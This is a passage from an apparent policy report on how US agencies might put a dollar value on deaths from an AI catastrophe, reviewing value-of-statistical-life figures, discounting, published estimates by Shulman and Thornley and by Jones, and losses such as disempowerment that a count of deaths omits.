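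According to EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the agency's default value of a statistical life is based on 26 studies, 21 of wages and five using surveys. The default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, and analysts are to apply it regardless of the age or income of the people at risk. Fortune (2026) puts the figure at about $11.7 million today.

HHS and the Department of Transportation adjust their values each year for inflation and for growth in real income, because people tend to pay more for safety as they get richer. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) started from $9.1 million for 2012. HHS started from $9.0 million for 2013, the midpoint from a review of published studies. HHS also projects its values forward, assuming the VSL will grow as fast as real earnings, at about 1.1% a year, which brings its central estimate to $15.6 million in 2035.

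This growth offsets part of the discounting applied to future deaths from AI. If the growth continues, preventing a death in 2050 will be worth about $18.4 million in that year. The equivalent today is $9.1 million at a 3% discount rate and $3.6 million at 7%.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 reports that most studies put the VSL between roughly $1 million and $10 million in 2001 dollars, but it doesn't set a single value. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) converts the upper end to about $16 million in 2023 dollars. The agencies' central values are therefore toward the top of the range, and HHS's high estimate is above it.

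#### EPA's retreat from pricing some deaths

An agency may have a VSL and not use it. In an analysis of a rule on combustion turbines published on January 12, 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). EPA had interviewed 12 experts about fine particles two decades earlier. It said that its past estimates had given the public false precision, and that it would not resume monetizing these benefits until it was "confident enough in the modeling".

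Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reject this reasoning. They point out that EPA had reported the uncertainty for decades, using ranges and probability distributions that outside scientists reviewed. EPA also kept giving dollar figures for the industry's compliance costs, which are uncertain too, and discussed that uncertainty in only six lines of the turbine analysis.

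Fortune describes the new value of a life in these air rules as zero. But EPA has kept the VSL in its general guidance and still puts a dollar value on some health effects elsewhere. *Economic Comments Related to the Economic Analyses and Rule Text* (Guignet 2026), a memo written for environmental groups, reviews two drinking-water proposals from this year. In at least one of them, EPA compares the cost savings with a dollar estimate of the health benefits lost. Guignet criticizes EPA for using discount rates of 3% and 7% for one proposal and 2% for the other.

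An AI agency that had to meet EPA's new standard of confidence could not put a dollar value on deaths from AI, because the evidence on AI catastrophes is much weaker than the evidence on particles. Under the approach that Hubbell and Krupnick defend, the agency could still give a dollar estimate, as long as it showed how wide the range was.

### One value for all ages

An extinction event would kill children as well as adults, so an agency has to decide whether to value their lives equally. In April 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the value of a statistical life for people under 18 at twice the adult value, or about $26 million. Analysts were to use the doubled value in sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a result depends on its assumptions. The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, and went back to a single value for all ages.

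The Federal Register notice gives several reasons against doubling the value for children. No other agency did so. The evidence came from only four surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and Orlando, and they asked about deaths from illness, whereas the commission deals with dangerous products. A doubled value would also drop by half on a person's 18th birthday. The commission thought courts might strike down rules based on a doubled value, and that doubling could look like a way of inflating benefits.

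The withdrawal makes a moderate difference for a catastrophe that kills people of all ages at the same rate. Children are a little over a fifth of the US population, so counting each child's death double would raise the average value per death from $13 million to almost $16 million. The benefit of the rule would also rise by about 21%. An agency could still report the higher figure as a sensitivity test, but it would have to answer the commission's objections.

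If every death has the same dollar value, the victims' ages don't affect the benefit. Preventing a pandemic that would kill 100,000 people in their eighties is then worth the same as preventing one that would kill 100,000 schoolchildren.

### Counting years of life

The alternative is to value each year of life that a rule saves. Kearsley explains how HHS derives its value per life-year from the VSL. A 40-year-old American can expect to live another 40.7 years. HHS discounts those years, just as an agency discounts other future benefits, which reduces them to the equivalent of 23.1 years at a 3% rate. Dividing the VSL by that number gives the value of one year:

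$14.1 million ÷ 23.1 ≈ $611,000

At a 7% discount rate, the 40.7 years equal 13.7 discounted years, each worth about $1.03 million. The value per year is higher because the same VSL is divided by fewer years.

The method uses age 40 because that is roughly the average age in the studies behind the VSL. At a 3% discount rate, a child with 70 years left to live has about 29 discounted years, worth $17.8 million, and an older person with ten years left has 8.5, worth $5.2 million. At 7%, the gap narrows to about $14.6 million for the child and $7.2 million for the older person, because distant years add little to the total.

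For an event that kills people of all ages, the choice between the two methods makes little difference. Shulman and Thornley calculate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that if the whole US population died in 2033, about 14.6 billion years of life would be lost, or around 44 years per person. That is close to the 40.7 years HHS uses for a typical 40-year-old. The choice matters more for catastrophes with survivors, such as a pandemic or power grid failure that mainly kills older and sicker people. Valuing life-years would also bring political trouble. In 2003 EPA applied a lower value to people over 65 in an analysis of an air pollution plan, and agencies stopped doing so after an outcry.

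### Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion

Shulman and Thornley use the VSL to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they claim, would lower the probability of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

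With fewer than 9 billion people alive, a death toll of 5 billion means that each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying. The calculation, with their rounding, is:

lives saved = 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500

value = 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

value today = $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. An estimated 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

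#### Where the endpoint changes

To show that the risk is large enough for such a reduction to be plausible, Shulman and Thornley combine three of Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these events is 17%, or about 1.85% per decade.

Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for pandemics are probabilities of existential catastrophe, which people may survive. Shulman and Thornley treat them as probabilities that 5 billion people die. For nuclear war, they use Ord's 5% for a full-scale war instead of his 0.1% for an existential catastrophe, because a war could kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. They also note that 3% is too low for pandemics for the same reason. But they don't lower the 10% to exclude futures in which AI takes permanent control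 and most people live on.

Changing the endpoint affects the $646 billion only indirectly. The formula doesn't use the 17%. It uses the reduction of 0.1 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley assert for catastrophes with 5 billion deaths, so a reader who accepts that reduction on its own merits can accept the result. But if less of Ord's risk is lethal, the package has less risk to remove. The table lowers the share of Ord's AI estimate that would kill 5 billion people and assumes that the package always removes about 5.4% of the lethal risk. The discount rate is 7% throughout.

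| Share of Ord's AI risk that is lethal | Lethal risk over ten years, all three sources | Benefit at $7 million per death | Benefit at $14.2 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.85% | $646 billion | $1,310 billion |
| Half | 1.32% | $461 billion | $934 billion |
| A quarter | 1.06% | $371 billion | $753 billion |
| None | 0.81% | $284 billion | $575 billion |

At $7 million per death, the package is worth its $400 billion cost only if at least a third of the AI risk is lethal. At the Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, it is worth the cost even if none of the AI risk is lethal. The conclusion therefore still holds when the endpoint changes, although with the lowest inputs it depends on what an AI catastrophe would be like.

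The loss may also be smaller than the table suggests, because Shulman and Thornley assume that every catastrophe kills only five-ninths (56%) of humanity. If half of Ord's AI catastrophes killed everyone and the other half killed nobody, the average toll would be 50%, and the benefit would fall by only about 6%. Greenblatt's guess of 51% for an AI takeover would give nearly the same result. Overcounting deaths in catastrophes that kill nobody nearly offsets undercounting them in catastrophes that kill everyone, but only by coincidence.

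#### Their defenses

Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose low inputs. Their $7 million VSL was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, when its main figure was $11.8 million. They used the higher of the two discount rates that OIRA requires, and assumed the government pays all the costs at once while the benefit arrives after ten years. At 3%, the $646 billion benefit would be about $945 billion. Their best guess is that the package would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, the $11.8 million VSL and a 3% rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

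They also leave out every disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people and every death abroad. For pandemics, the smaller disasters alone are enough to justify the spending. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. That argument relies on a disaster that has already happened, and no past AI disaster could support the AI spending in the same way.

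Shulman and Thornley also value the benefits in life-years, using $100,000 per year of healthy life, a figure based on spending thresholds in medicine. At that rate the package is worth $412 billion, only just above its cost. The $100,000 is much lower than HHS's value per life-year and implies about $4.4 million per death, less than even HHS's low VSL. At $50,000 per year, the package would fail the cost-benefit test, though they think many individual measures would still pass.

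An agency writing an AI rule could not use the $646 billion figure, because the reduction of 0.1 percentage points covers all three dangers. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package's cost. With the same low inputs, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by about 1 in 65,000. If only a quarter of existential catastrophes from AI are that deadly, the spending would have to lower the existential risk from AI by about 1 in 16,000. Both are small reductions, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the 0.1-point reduction would come from AI.

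### Jones's 15.8% of GDP

In a January 2025 working paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a typical person who can give up some income over the next ten years to reduce a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. Spending more leaves less to consume now but raises the chance of being alive to consume later. The best level of spending is the point at which one more dollar brings a dollar's worth of benefit.

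The baseline has a 1% risk of extinction if nobody spends anything. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest, and a second year's GDP would eliminate half of what remained. If society spends a share s of GDP every year for ten years, the risk is:

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10s)

Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Discounting, and allowing for people being ten years older when the danger arrives, lowers the multiple to roughly 120. In his model, the optimal share s is then 15.8%, which would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life reduces the optimal share to 8.3%.

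Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, drawing the extinction risk from between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The abstract of Jones's published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), stresses the more modest claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered.

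#### From disempowerment to death

Jones cites the medians of 5% and 10% from the survey by Grace and colleagues to show that experts take the risk seriously, and describes them as estimates of existential risk. Jones then models the risk as a chance of dying and compares it with COVID-19's 0.3% mortality rate. But the survey asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, so part of the probability covers futures in which people survive.

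The estimates also cover different periods, about a decade for Jones and either 100 years or no time limit for the survey's questions. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% per decade. If half of that is extinction and disempowerment kills nobody, the chance of dying in a decade is about 0.26%. Putting 0.26% into Jones's formula lowers the optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to about 0.9%, and the formula gives zero for any risk below 0.24%.

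Jones's 1% is reasonably defensible because it is far below the survey's medians. If the whole 5% fell within the next decade, only a fifth of it would have to be lethal to produce a 1% risk of death. Jones admits that the size of the risk is uncertain, and the baseline gives no weight to future generations or to the longer and richer lives that AI might bring. A survey about deaths would still be a better source. The LEAP experts gave a 5% chance, by 2050, to rapid AI progress and the death of a tenth of humanity. If the average catastrophe kills 48% of people, that is a risk of dying of about 2.4%.

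#### A problem with the units

The working paper's supposedly optimal policy, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, would cost more than twice its greatest possible benefit, which is a more serious problem than the choice of survey. GDP per person is about $85,000, so the policy would cost each person about $134,000. In the model, no amount of spending can reduce the risk by more than 0.5 percentage points, which is worth $50,000 per person at $10 million per life.

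The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. In the model, the ten years are a single period, so income and spending are ten-year amounts, but the value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption. As a multiple of ten years' consumption, it would be a tenth as large. With only that correction, optimal spending at the baseline is zero, and the first dollar is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction within the decade is above about 2.4%.

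With the corrected units, whether any spending is justified could depend on the endpoint. A 5% risk of extinction within ten years would justify some spending, but a 5% risk of extinction or disempowerment would not if extinction made up less than about half of that risk.

The simpler calculation in Jones's introduction doesn't have this problem. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, or roughly 5–10% of income a year over one or two decades. That is the most it would be worth paying if the spending removed the whole risk, and the calculation doesn't show that any available policy would do so.

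Jones also assumes that spending is less effective than Shulman and Thornley do. Their $400 billion is about 1.4% of one year's US GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that amount would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth of the 0.1 that they assume. If their package worked no better than that, its benefit would be about $31 billion instead of $646 billion. Some of the gap may be real, since their package includes measures against pandemics that governments understand much better than AI safety. But neither figure comes from a tested program. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many possible versions of the present world and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Jones picks 50% as a baseline and tries values from 0% to 99%.

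## Whether the value of a statistical life holds when most people could die

Economists measure the VSL on small risks, usually near 1 in 10,000 a year. An agency that multiplies it by millions of expected deaths assumes that people would pay at the same rate to remove a much larger risk. It also assumes that a death counts the same whether one person dies or everyone does. At HHS's central value of $14.1 million, the lives of all 340 million US residents are worth about $4,800 trillion, or 165 years of the country's GDP. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, get about $3,000 trillion with a lower VSL, and compare it with roughly $800 trillion for the present value of US output over the next 40 years.

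Americans could never pay these sums, but the VSL doesn't imply that they would, because the amount people will pay per unit of risk reduction can fall as the risk grows. In *Rethinking the Value of Life*, Broughel calls the distinction between pricing small risks and pricing lives semantics. An agency that expects a rule to save two people multiplies the VSL by two, Broughel argues, and a death is never a small event for the person who dies. But the agency decides before anyone knows who will die, when each person's risk is usually tiny. An AI catastrophe is harder to value because each person's risk may be large even when the decision is made.

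### The most a person would pay

At $10 million per death, removing a 10% risk of death is worth $1 million per person. Few people have that much. Median household wealth in the United States was about $95,000 in 2016, including home equity.

A utility function, which gives a score for how well off a person is at each level of consumption, can show what people might pay instead. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses several, including this one:

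u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Here c is a person's yearly consumption as a multiple of today's US average. Death scores zero, and living at today's average scores 6. Jones chose the 7 so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which roughly matches a VSL of $10 million.

Suppose a person faces a single immediate risk of death, p, and can remove it by giving up a share x of their consumption every year for the rest of their life. If they don't pay, they have a 1 − p chance of living at today's standard. If they pay, they are certain to live, but at a lower standard. They will pay up to the point where the two are equally good:

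6 × (1 − p) = 7 − 1/(1 − x)

x = 6p / (1 + 6p)

Straight multiplication would give 6p. The two nearly agree for a tiny risk, because the denominator is then almost one. For a 10% risk, straight multiplication gives 60% of lifetime consumption, but the most the person would pay is 37.5%. Even to escape certain death, they would give up no more than six-sevenths, because under the function, life on less than a seventh of today's average consumption is worse than death.

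The same function gives the compensation, y, that a person would demand for accepting the risk:

(1 − p) × [7 − 1/(1 + y)] = 6

y = 6p / (1 − 7p)

This amount grows without limit as the risk approaches one in seven, and beyond that no sum is enough. Even unlimited wealth can't raise the score above 7, and a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth only the 6 the person already has.

The table converts these shares into dollars for a person with a VSL of $10 million, whose lifetime consumption is about $1.67 million, or $42,000 a year for 40 years.

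| Risk of death | Straight multiplication | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $999 | $1,001 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $94,000 | $108,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $385,000 | $769,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $625,000 | $3.3 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.25 million | No sum is enough |

Under the tournament experts' power law, the average American has a 5.7% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2100. If we treat this as one immediate risk and multiply expected American deaths by $10 million, eliminating the risk is worth $194 trillion. The utility function lowers the figure by a quarter, to about $144 trillion.

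#### Tighter budgets

These payments come out of a lifetime's consumption, whereas *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt 2020) considers a household that has only $60,000 to spend and also has a VSL of $10 million. If the VSL rises in proportion to wealth, the household would pay $992 to cut one member's risk of dying that year by 1 in 10,000, $9,210 to cut it by 1 in 1,000 and $48,600 to cut it by 1 in 100. The payment per expected death prevented falls from $9.9 million for the smallest cut to $4.9 million for the largest.

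Hammitt finds it implausible that a household would spend $48,600 in this way, because it would have to give up most of its spending on housing, transport and food. People may instead set aside a limited share of their income for safety. If that share is 20%, this household would pay at most $12,000 for any cut in risk, or $1.2 million per expected death prevented for a cut of 1 in 100.

There is little direct evidence on what people would pay. In one survey that Hammitt describes, people imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of curing them and of leaving them bankrupt. On average, they valued an increase in the chance of a cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of staying solvent. Martin and Pindyck cite a study by Hugonnier and colleagues that used data on health spending and insurance to estimate that people would pay about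 $447,000 to avoid certain death, although the same study put the VSL at $8.4 million.

Cardoso and Dahis, in *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions*, also warn that multiplying deaths by the VSL is inaccurate for large changes in risk. The size of the error depends on the case. Hammitt reports that they found a rate only 9% to 15% below the VSL for social distancing in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic.

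### Whether to use payment or compensation

Agencies normally value safety by what people would pay for it, but there is a case for using the compensation people would require when someone else creates the risk. Most people never agreed to face a danger from AI, and if they have a right to be free of it, the relevant amount is what a developer would have to pay them to accept it. For a 10% risk, using compensation would raise the value per person from $625,000 to $3.3 million.

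However, compensation depends much more on the choice of utility function. Jones also uses a logarithmic function, in which the score rises without limit as consumption grows. With that function, a person would pay $752,000 to remove a 10% risk, not very different from $625,000. The compensation they would demand for accepting that risk falls by more than half, to about $1.6 million. For a 50% risk, which no sum could offset before, they would now accept $671 million.

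The choice of utility function also determines how much extinction risk people should accept in return for economic growth. Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. With the logarithmic function, it would be best to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With the function used in the table, it would be best to stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4%. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a planner acting for humanity might refuse to develop AI that could replace all human labor if the extinction risk can't be eliminated. This result changes only if the utility function has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer.

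Nobody knows which function is right for such extreme gains, so the amount people would pay to reduce the risk is a better basis for an agency's main estimate than the compensation they would require to accept it. Compensation would be more relevant to a proposal that weakened existing safeguards, because people would then take on a risk the law had protected them from.

### A small cut in a large risk

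The problem with large risks matters much less when a rule removes only a small part of the danger. In the running example, a rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 3% to 2.9%. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of Americans, each person's risk of death falls by 1 in 10,000, the size of risk that the wage studies cover. If it would kill 48% of them, each person's risk falls by about 1 in 2,100, and if it would kill everyone, by 1 in 1,000. Hammitt similarly argues that the total risk from COVID-19 may be too large for the usual VSL, but that a decision such as reopening schools may change that risk only slightly.

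The correction can also raise the estimate. The utility function gives a payment of about $10,240 per person for the cut in extinction risk from 3% to 2.9%, compared with $10,000 by straight multiplication. Money is less useful to people who are more likely to die, so they give up less by spending it. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. Here it raises the benefit for the whole country only from $3.4 trillion to $3.5 trillion, but it could almost double the VSL for someone with a 50% chance of surviving the year.

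Small cuts in risk can add up to a large one, though. If an agency issued 30 rules that each cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and valued each rule at $10 million per death prevented, the total benefit would be $102 trillion. But people would pay at most about $86 trillion to remove the whole 3% risk. An agency planning a series of AI rules should therefore value the series as a whole as well as each rule.

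The VSL also isn't known precisely for small risks. In many surveys, people say they would pay hardly more for a large cut in risk than for a small one, perhaps because a change from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 means little to them. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* proposes asking people about larger cuts, stated as percentages, and then correcting for the bias the larger cuts introduce.

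### Deaths that come together

The law professor Cass Sunstein argues that a more catastrophic risk should count for more than a less catastrophic one with the same expected deaths. He compares three problems: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die, a 50% chance that 400 will die, and the certain death of 200. Each has 200 expected deaths, but Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

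One reason for such a premium is that the survivors of a huge disaster might have no working hospitals, power grid or government. But an agency can count those harms directly, as further deaths and lower consumption. If it does, a premium for the same harms would count them twice.

The economist Thomas Schelling offered an argument against a premium. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying however they travel. If they take separate planes, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 75% chance that they all live and a 25% chance that they all die, leaving none of them to grieve. By this reasoning, deaths that happen together are less bad than the same number spread out. The argument is weaker for extinction, which also prevents every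 future generation from existing.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016) explain in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that fairness can also count against a premium for avoiding catastrophes. In an experiment by Keller and Sarin, people had to divide a limited amount of serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would give everyone a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to 50 islanders would lower their risk to 5% and leave the others at 15%. The expected number of deaths was 10 in both cases. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, although this made a very high death toll slightly more likely.

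#### What people say they want

Most surveys do not support a premium for deaths that occur together. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, published between 1981 and 2012, 13 show people preferring the more catastrophic option when the expected number of deaths is similar. Three show the opposite, and three are mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. The exceptions include a survey of 22 senior French officials and a study that asked about nuclear accidents.

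These answers are weak evidence about extinction. The choices were hypothetical, most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and the answers depended on the wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 78% of people chose to gamble with 600 lives when the researchers described the outcomes as deaths, but 72% chose the certain outcome when the researchers described the same outcomes as lives saved. People may also be unable to feel the difference between 100,000 deaths and 100 million, in which case their answers reflect numbness more than a considered view that large disasters deserve no extra weight.

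Extrapolating from small accidents to a catastrophe gives very different results depending on how harm is assumed to increase with deaths. Rheinberger estimated from choices about road accidents that harm rises with the number of deaths to the power of 0.84. If that held for 340 million deaths, each would count about 1/23 as much as a death in a single-fatality accident. With an exponent of 1.1, each would count seven times as much as a death in a single-fatality accident, and the total harm would be about 165 times as large as with 0.84. Surveys about a handful of road deaths can't show which exponent is right for extinction.

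#### Dread and uncertainty

People may also pay more to avoid a risk because it is new, frightening or poorly understood, even if the deaths are no more concentrated. In a survey during the 2003 SARS epidemic in Taiwan, the amounts people said they would pay for a vaccine implied a VSL of $3 million to $12 million. A survey two years earlier had found $1.5 million to $2.2 million for fatal lung diseases caused by air pollution. Hammitt concludes that fear and uncertainty could justify at least doubling the VSL, but that the evidence is weak and answers given during an epidemic may reflect panic rather than considered judgment.

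An agency could reasonably leave both kinds of premium out of its main estimate and show a doubled VSL as a sensitivity test. For the rule that cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, doubling the VSL would raise the benefit from $3.4 trillion to $6.8 trillion. The agency should present any larger premium as a policy choice.

### Counting lost output as well

Adding all the economic output lost in a catastrophe to the value of the deaths would count some of the loss twice. In the standard model behind the value of a statistical life (VSL), people pay to survive partly because they would lose their future earnings if they died, so the VSL already includes the consumption that victims would have enjoyed.

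Suppose a catastrophe kills a tenth of Americans and reduces annual GDP by a quarter, from about $29 trillion to $21.7 trillion, a loss of $7.2 trillion. The victims' share of output was $2.9 trillion, and the VSL already covers most of what that output was worth to them. The other $4.3 trillion is lost because output per survivor falls from $85,000 to about $71,000. The agency can add this amount to the VSL total. It could also add what the victims would have paid in taxes or given to others, if it has evidence on the amount. Extinction leaves no survivors, so in that case the agency should add nothing for lost output.

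### Posner's lower value for remote risks

Richard Posner, a federal judge and law professor, applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism in *Catastrophe* (2004). He mentioned attacks by superintelligent machines but set them aside because he thought they were decades away. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) describes his calculations and criticizes several of them.

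For an asteroid that kills everyone, Posner started with 6 billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. For a smaller asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, he used $2 million per death and got $3,000 trillion. On these figures, extinction would cost a fifth as much as the death of a quarter of humanity.

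Posner cut the value of life a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. He argued that no studies of people's choices cover risks that small and that people tend to ignore them. Parson finds neither argument persuasive. At $5 million per life, the payment for removing a one-in-a-million risk is only $5, so researchers would struggle to observe it. People do ignore some tiny risks, but they overestimate others, especially those they dread or can't control. In a consistent model, the value per unit of risk changes when risks are large but is roughly constant below about 1 in 1,000.

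An agency has no good reason to adopt Posner's cutoff, which would make the value of each death in an AI analysis depend on the analysis's end date. In 2022, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was one in a million by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, which averages about 1 in 20,000 a year. With a normal VSL of $10 million, the rule would value each death at $100,000 in an analysis that stopped in 2030 and at the full $10 million in one that ran to 2100.

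Posner's more useful idea was to divide current spending on a risk by the cost of the catastrophe to find how likely the catastrophe would have to be to justify that spending. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. For the smaller asteroid, $4 million ÷ $3,000 trillion is about 1 in 750 million, whereas the estimated chance of an impact was 1 in 250,000 a year. Posner concluded that the country should spend more. Parson agrees in this case but points out that the ratio doesn't show whether more spending would lower the risk, and if no measure can lower it, the right amount to spend is zero.

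According to Reason magazine, Posner said in a talk that a plague that killed 100 million Americans would cost $1,000 trillion, with $700 trillion for the deaths, at $7 million each, and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. An agency that copied this method would increase its estimate by 43% and would have to explain which suffering the VSL leaves out. The VSL might leave out survivors' grief, but it probably already includes victims' fear of dying, since that fear is part of the reason they would pay to avoid the risk.

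### Weitzman's value for a whole civilization

In a 2009 paper on climate change, which Rheinberger and Treich discuss, the economist Martin Weitzman compared a society paying to lower the chance of its own destruction with a person paying to lower their risk of death. Dividing the society's payment by the change in probability gives a value for civilization, just as the same calculation gives the VSL for a person.

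If the United States would give up 1% of a year's GDP, or about $290 billion, to lower the chance of its destruction by 0.1 percentage points, the implied value of its survival is $290 trillion. Adding up a VSL of $10 million for each resident gives $3,400 trillion. The country's value could be higher than the summed VSLs if people care about its survival beyond their own lives, or lower if they are unwilling to pay as much together as the VSL implies. Economists can't settle this as they do for the VSL, using labor market data, because there is no comparable market in which many societies accept different risks of destruction for different sums.

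Weitzman also argued that cost-benefit analysis breaks down for "fat-tailed" risks, in which the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. In many utility functions, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A tiny chance of losing almost everything can then make the expected harm infinite, and any rule that reduces that chance would pass a cost-benefit test. Much of the debate about this result has been over whether such utility functions are reasonable. Putting a finite value on the end of civilization avoids the infinity, but the result of the analysis then depends heavily on that value.

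An agency that counts deaths already has a limit on the loss it can count, because a catastrophe can kill no more than 340 million Americans. It could use the sum of their VSLs in its main estimate and show how the benefit would change if it also assigned a value to civilization. For a rule that lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, each $1,000 trillion assigned to civilization adds $1 trillion to the benefit.

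### Lost lives, lost consumption and several threats at once

Martin and Pindyck put deaths and economic losses in the same model by converting each death into an equivalent fall in consumption. They assume the VSL is seven times a person's lifetime consumption. With moderate aversion to risk, the death of 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption, and the death of 10% as bad as a 41% fall. The formula is the one for the most a person would pay, with 7 in place of 6. Even if everyone dies, the equivalent loss is 87.5%, so it never exceeds what people have.

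Their earlier work used a simpler conversion. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?*, it treated a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people as equivalent to a 17.5% fall in consumption, or five times the share killed. At that rate, a 20% death toll would equal the loss of all consumption, so the conversion could not represent a higher toll.

An agency should not multiply these percentages by a change in probability, because the 41% is what people would give up to prevent the deaths for certain. For a rule that makes such a catastrophe 0.1 percentage points less likely, the model gives almost the same answer as multiplying the expected number of deaths prevented by the VSL, because the payment is small.

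Martin and Pindyck also estimate that society would pay around 10% of consumption every year to end the threat of major pandemics, assuming that one occurs about every 50 years and kills 4% of the population on average. The figure is still several percent if a life is worth only two or three times lifetime consumption. About 40% of the payment is due to the separate threat of economic collapses, because people who might become poorer place a higher value on avoiding further losses. An agency that ignored other dangers could therefore undervalue a rule on AI.

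However, the amounts people would pay to end separate threats can't be added together. In the same model, people would give up about 23% of consumption to end the threat of economic collapses, but less than 31% to end both threats. Martin and Pindyck (2017) point out in *Death and Destruction* that measures against five catastrophes might each pass a cost-benefit test on its own when only three are worth taking.

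Jones's utility function can reproduce this result. Suppose there are five independent threats, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and removing each one costs 22% of remaining consumption. Considered alone, each removal is clearly worthwhile, because people would pay up to 37.5% of their consumption for it. But each payment leaves people poorer, so the next one lowers their utility more. It is best to remove three threats. Removing all five would leave people with 29% of their original consumption, and they would be slightly worse off than if they had removed none.

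Cheap measures would hardly change what people could afford to spend on other dangers. Shulman and Thornley's whole package, for example, costs about 1.4% of one year's GDP. A program costing around 15.8% of GDP a year, the figure in Jones's later paper, would change what they could afford considerably, and the government would have to value that program together with its spending on pandemics and nuclear war.

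## Losses that a count of deaths leaves out

The value of a statistical life (VSL), with some adjustment for large risks, can be used to price the deaths in an AI catastrophe. Four other losses could be just as serious. People might survive but permanently lose control of their future, live under authoritarian rule that never ends, or live in lasting misery. If everyone died, later generations would never exist. An agency that multiplies expected deaths by a VSL of $14.1 million gives all four losses a value of zero.

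### What the four losses are

Permanent disempowerment could happen gradually and without a disaster, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who similarly fears that within 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science. Elected officials might then have little left to decide, even if elections continued.

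Under lasting authoritarian rule, everyone outside the ruling group loses the means to remove it from power. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a milder version in its 2026 LEAP survey. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are currently authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, and the median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) will become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that the total will reach five or more. Experts who gave higher numbers argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

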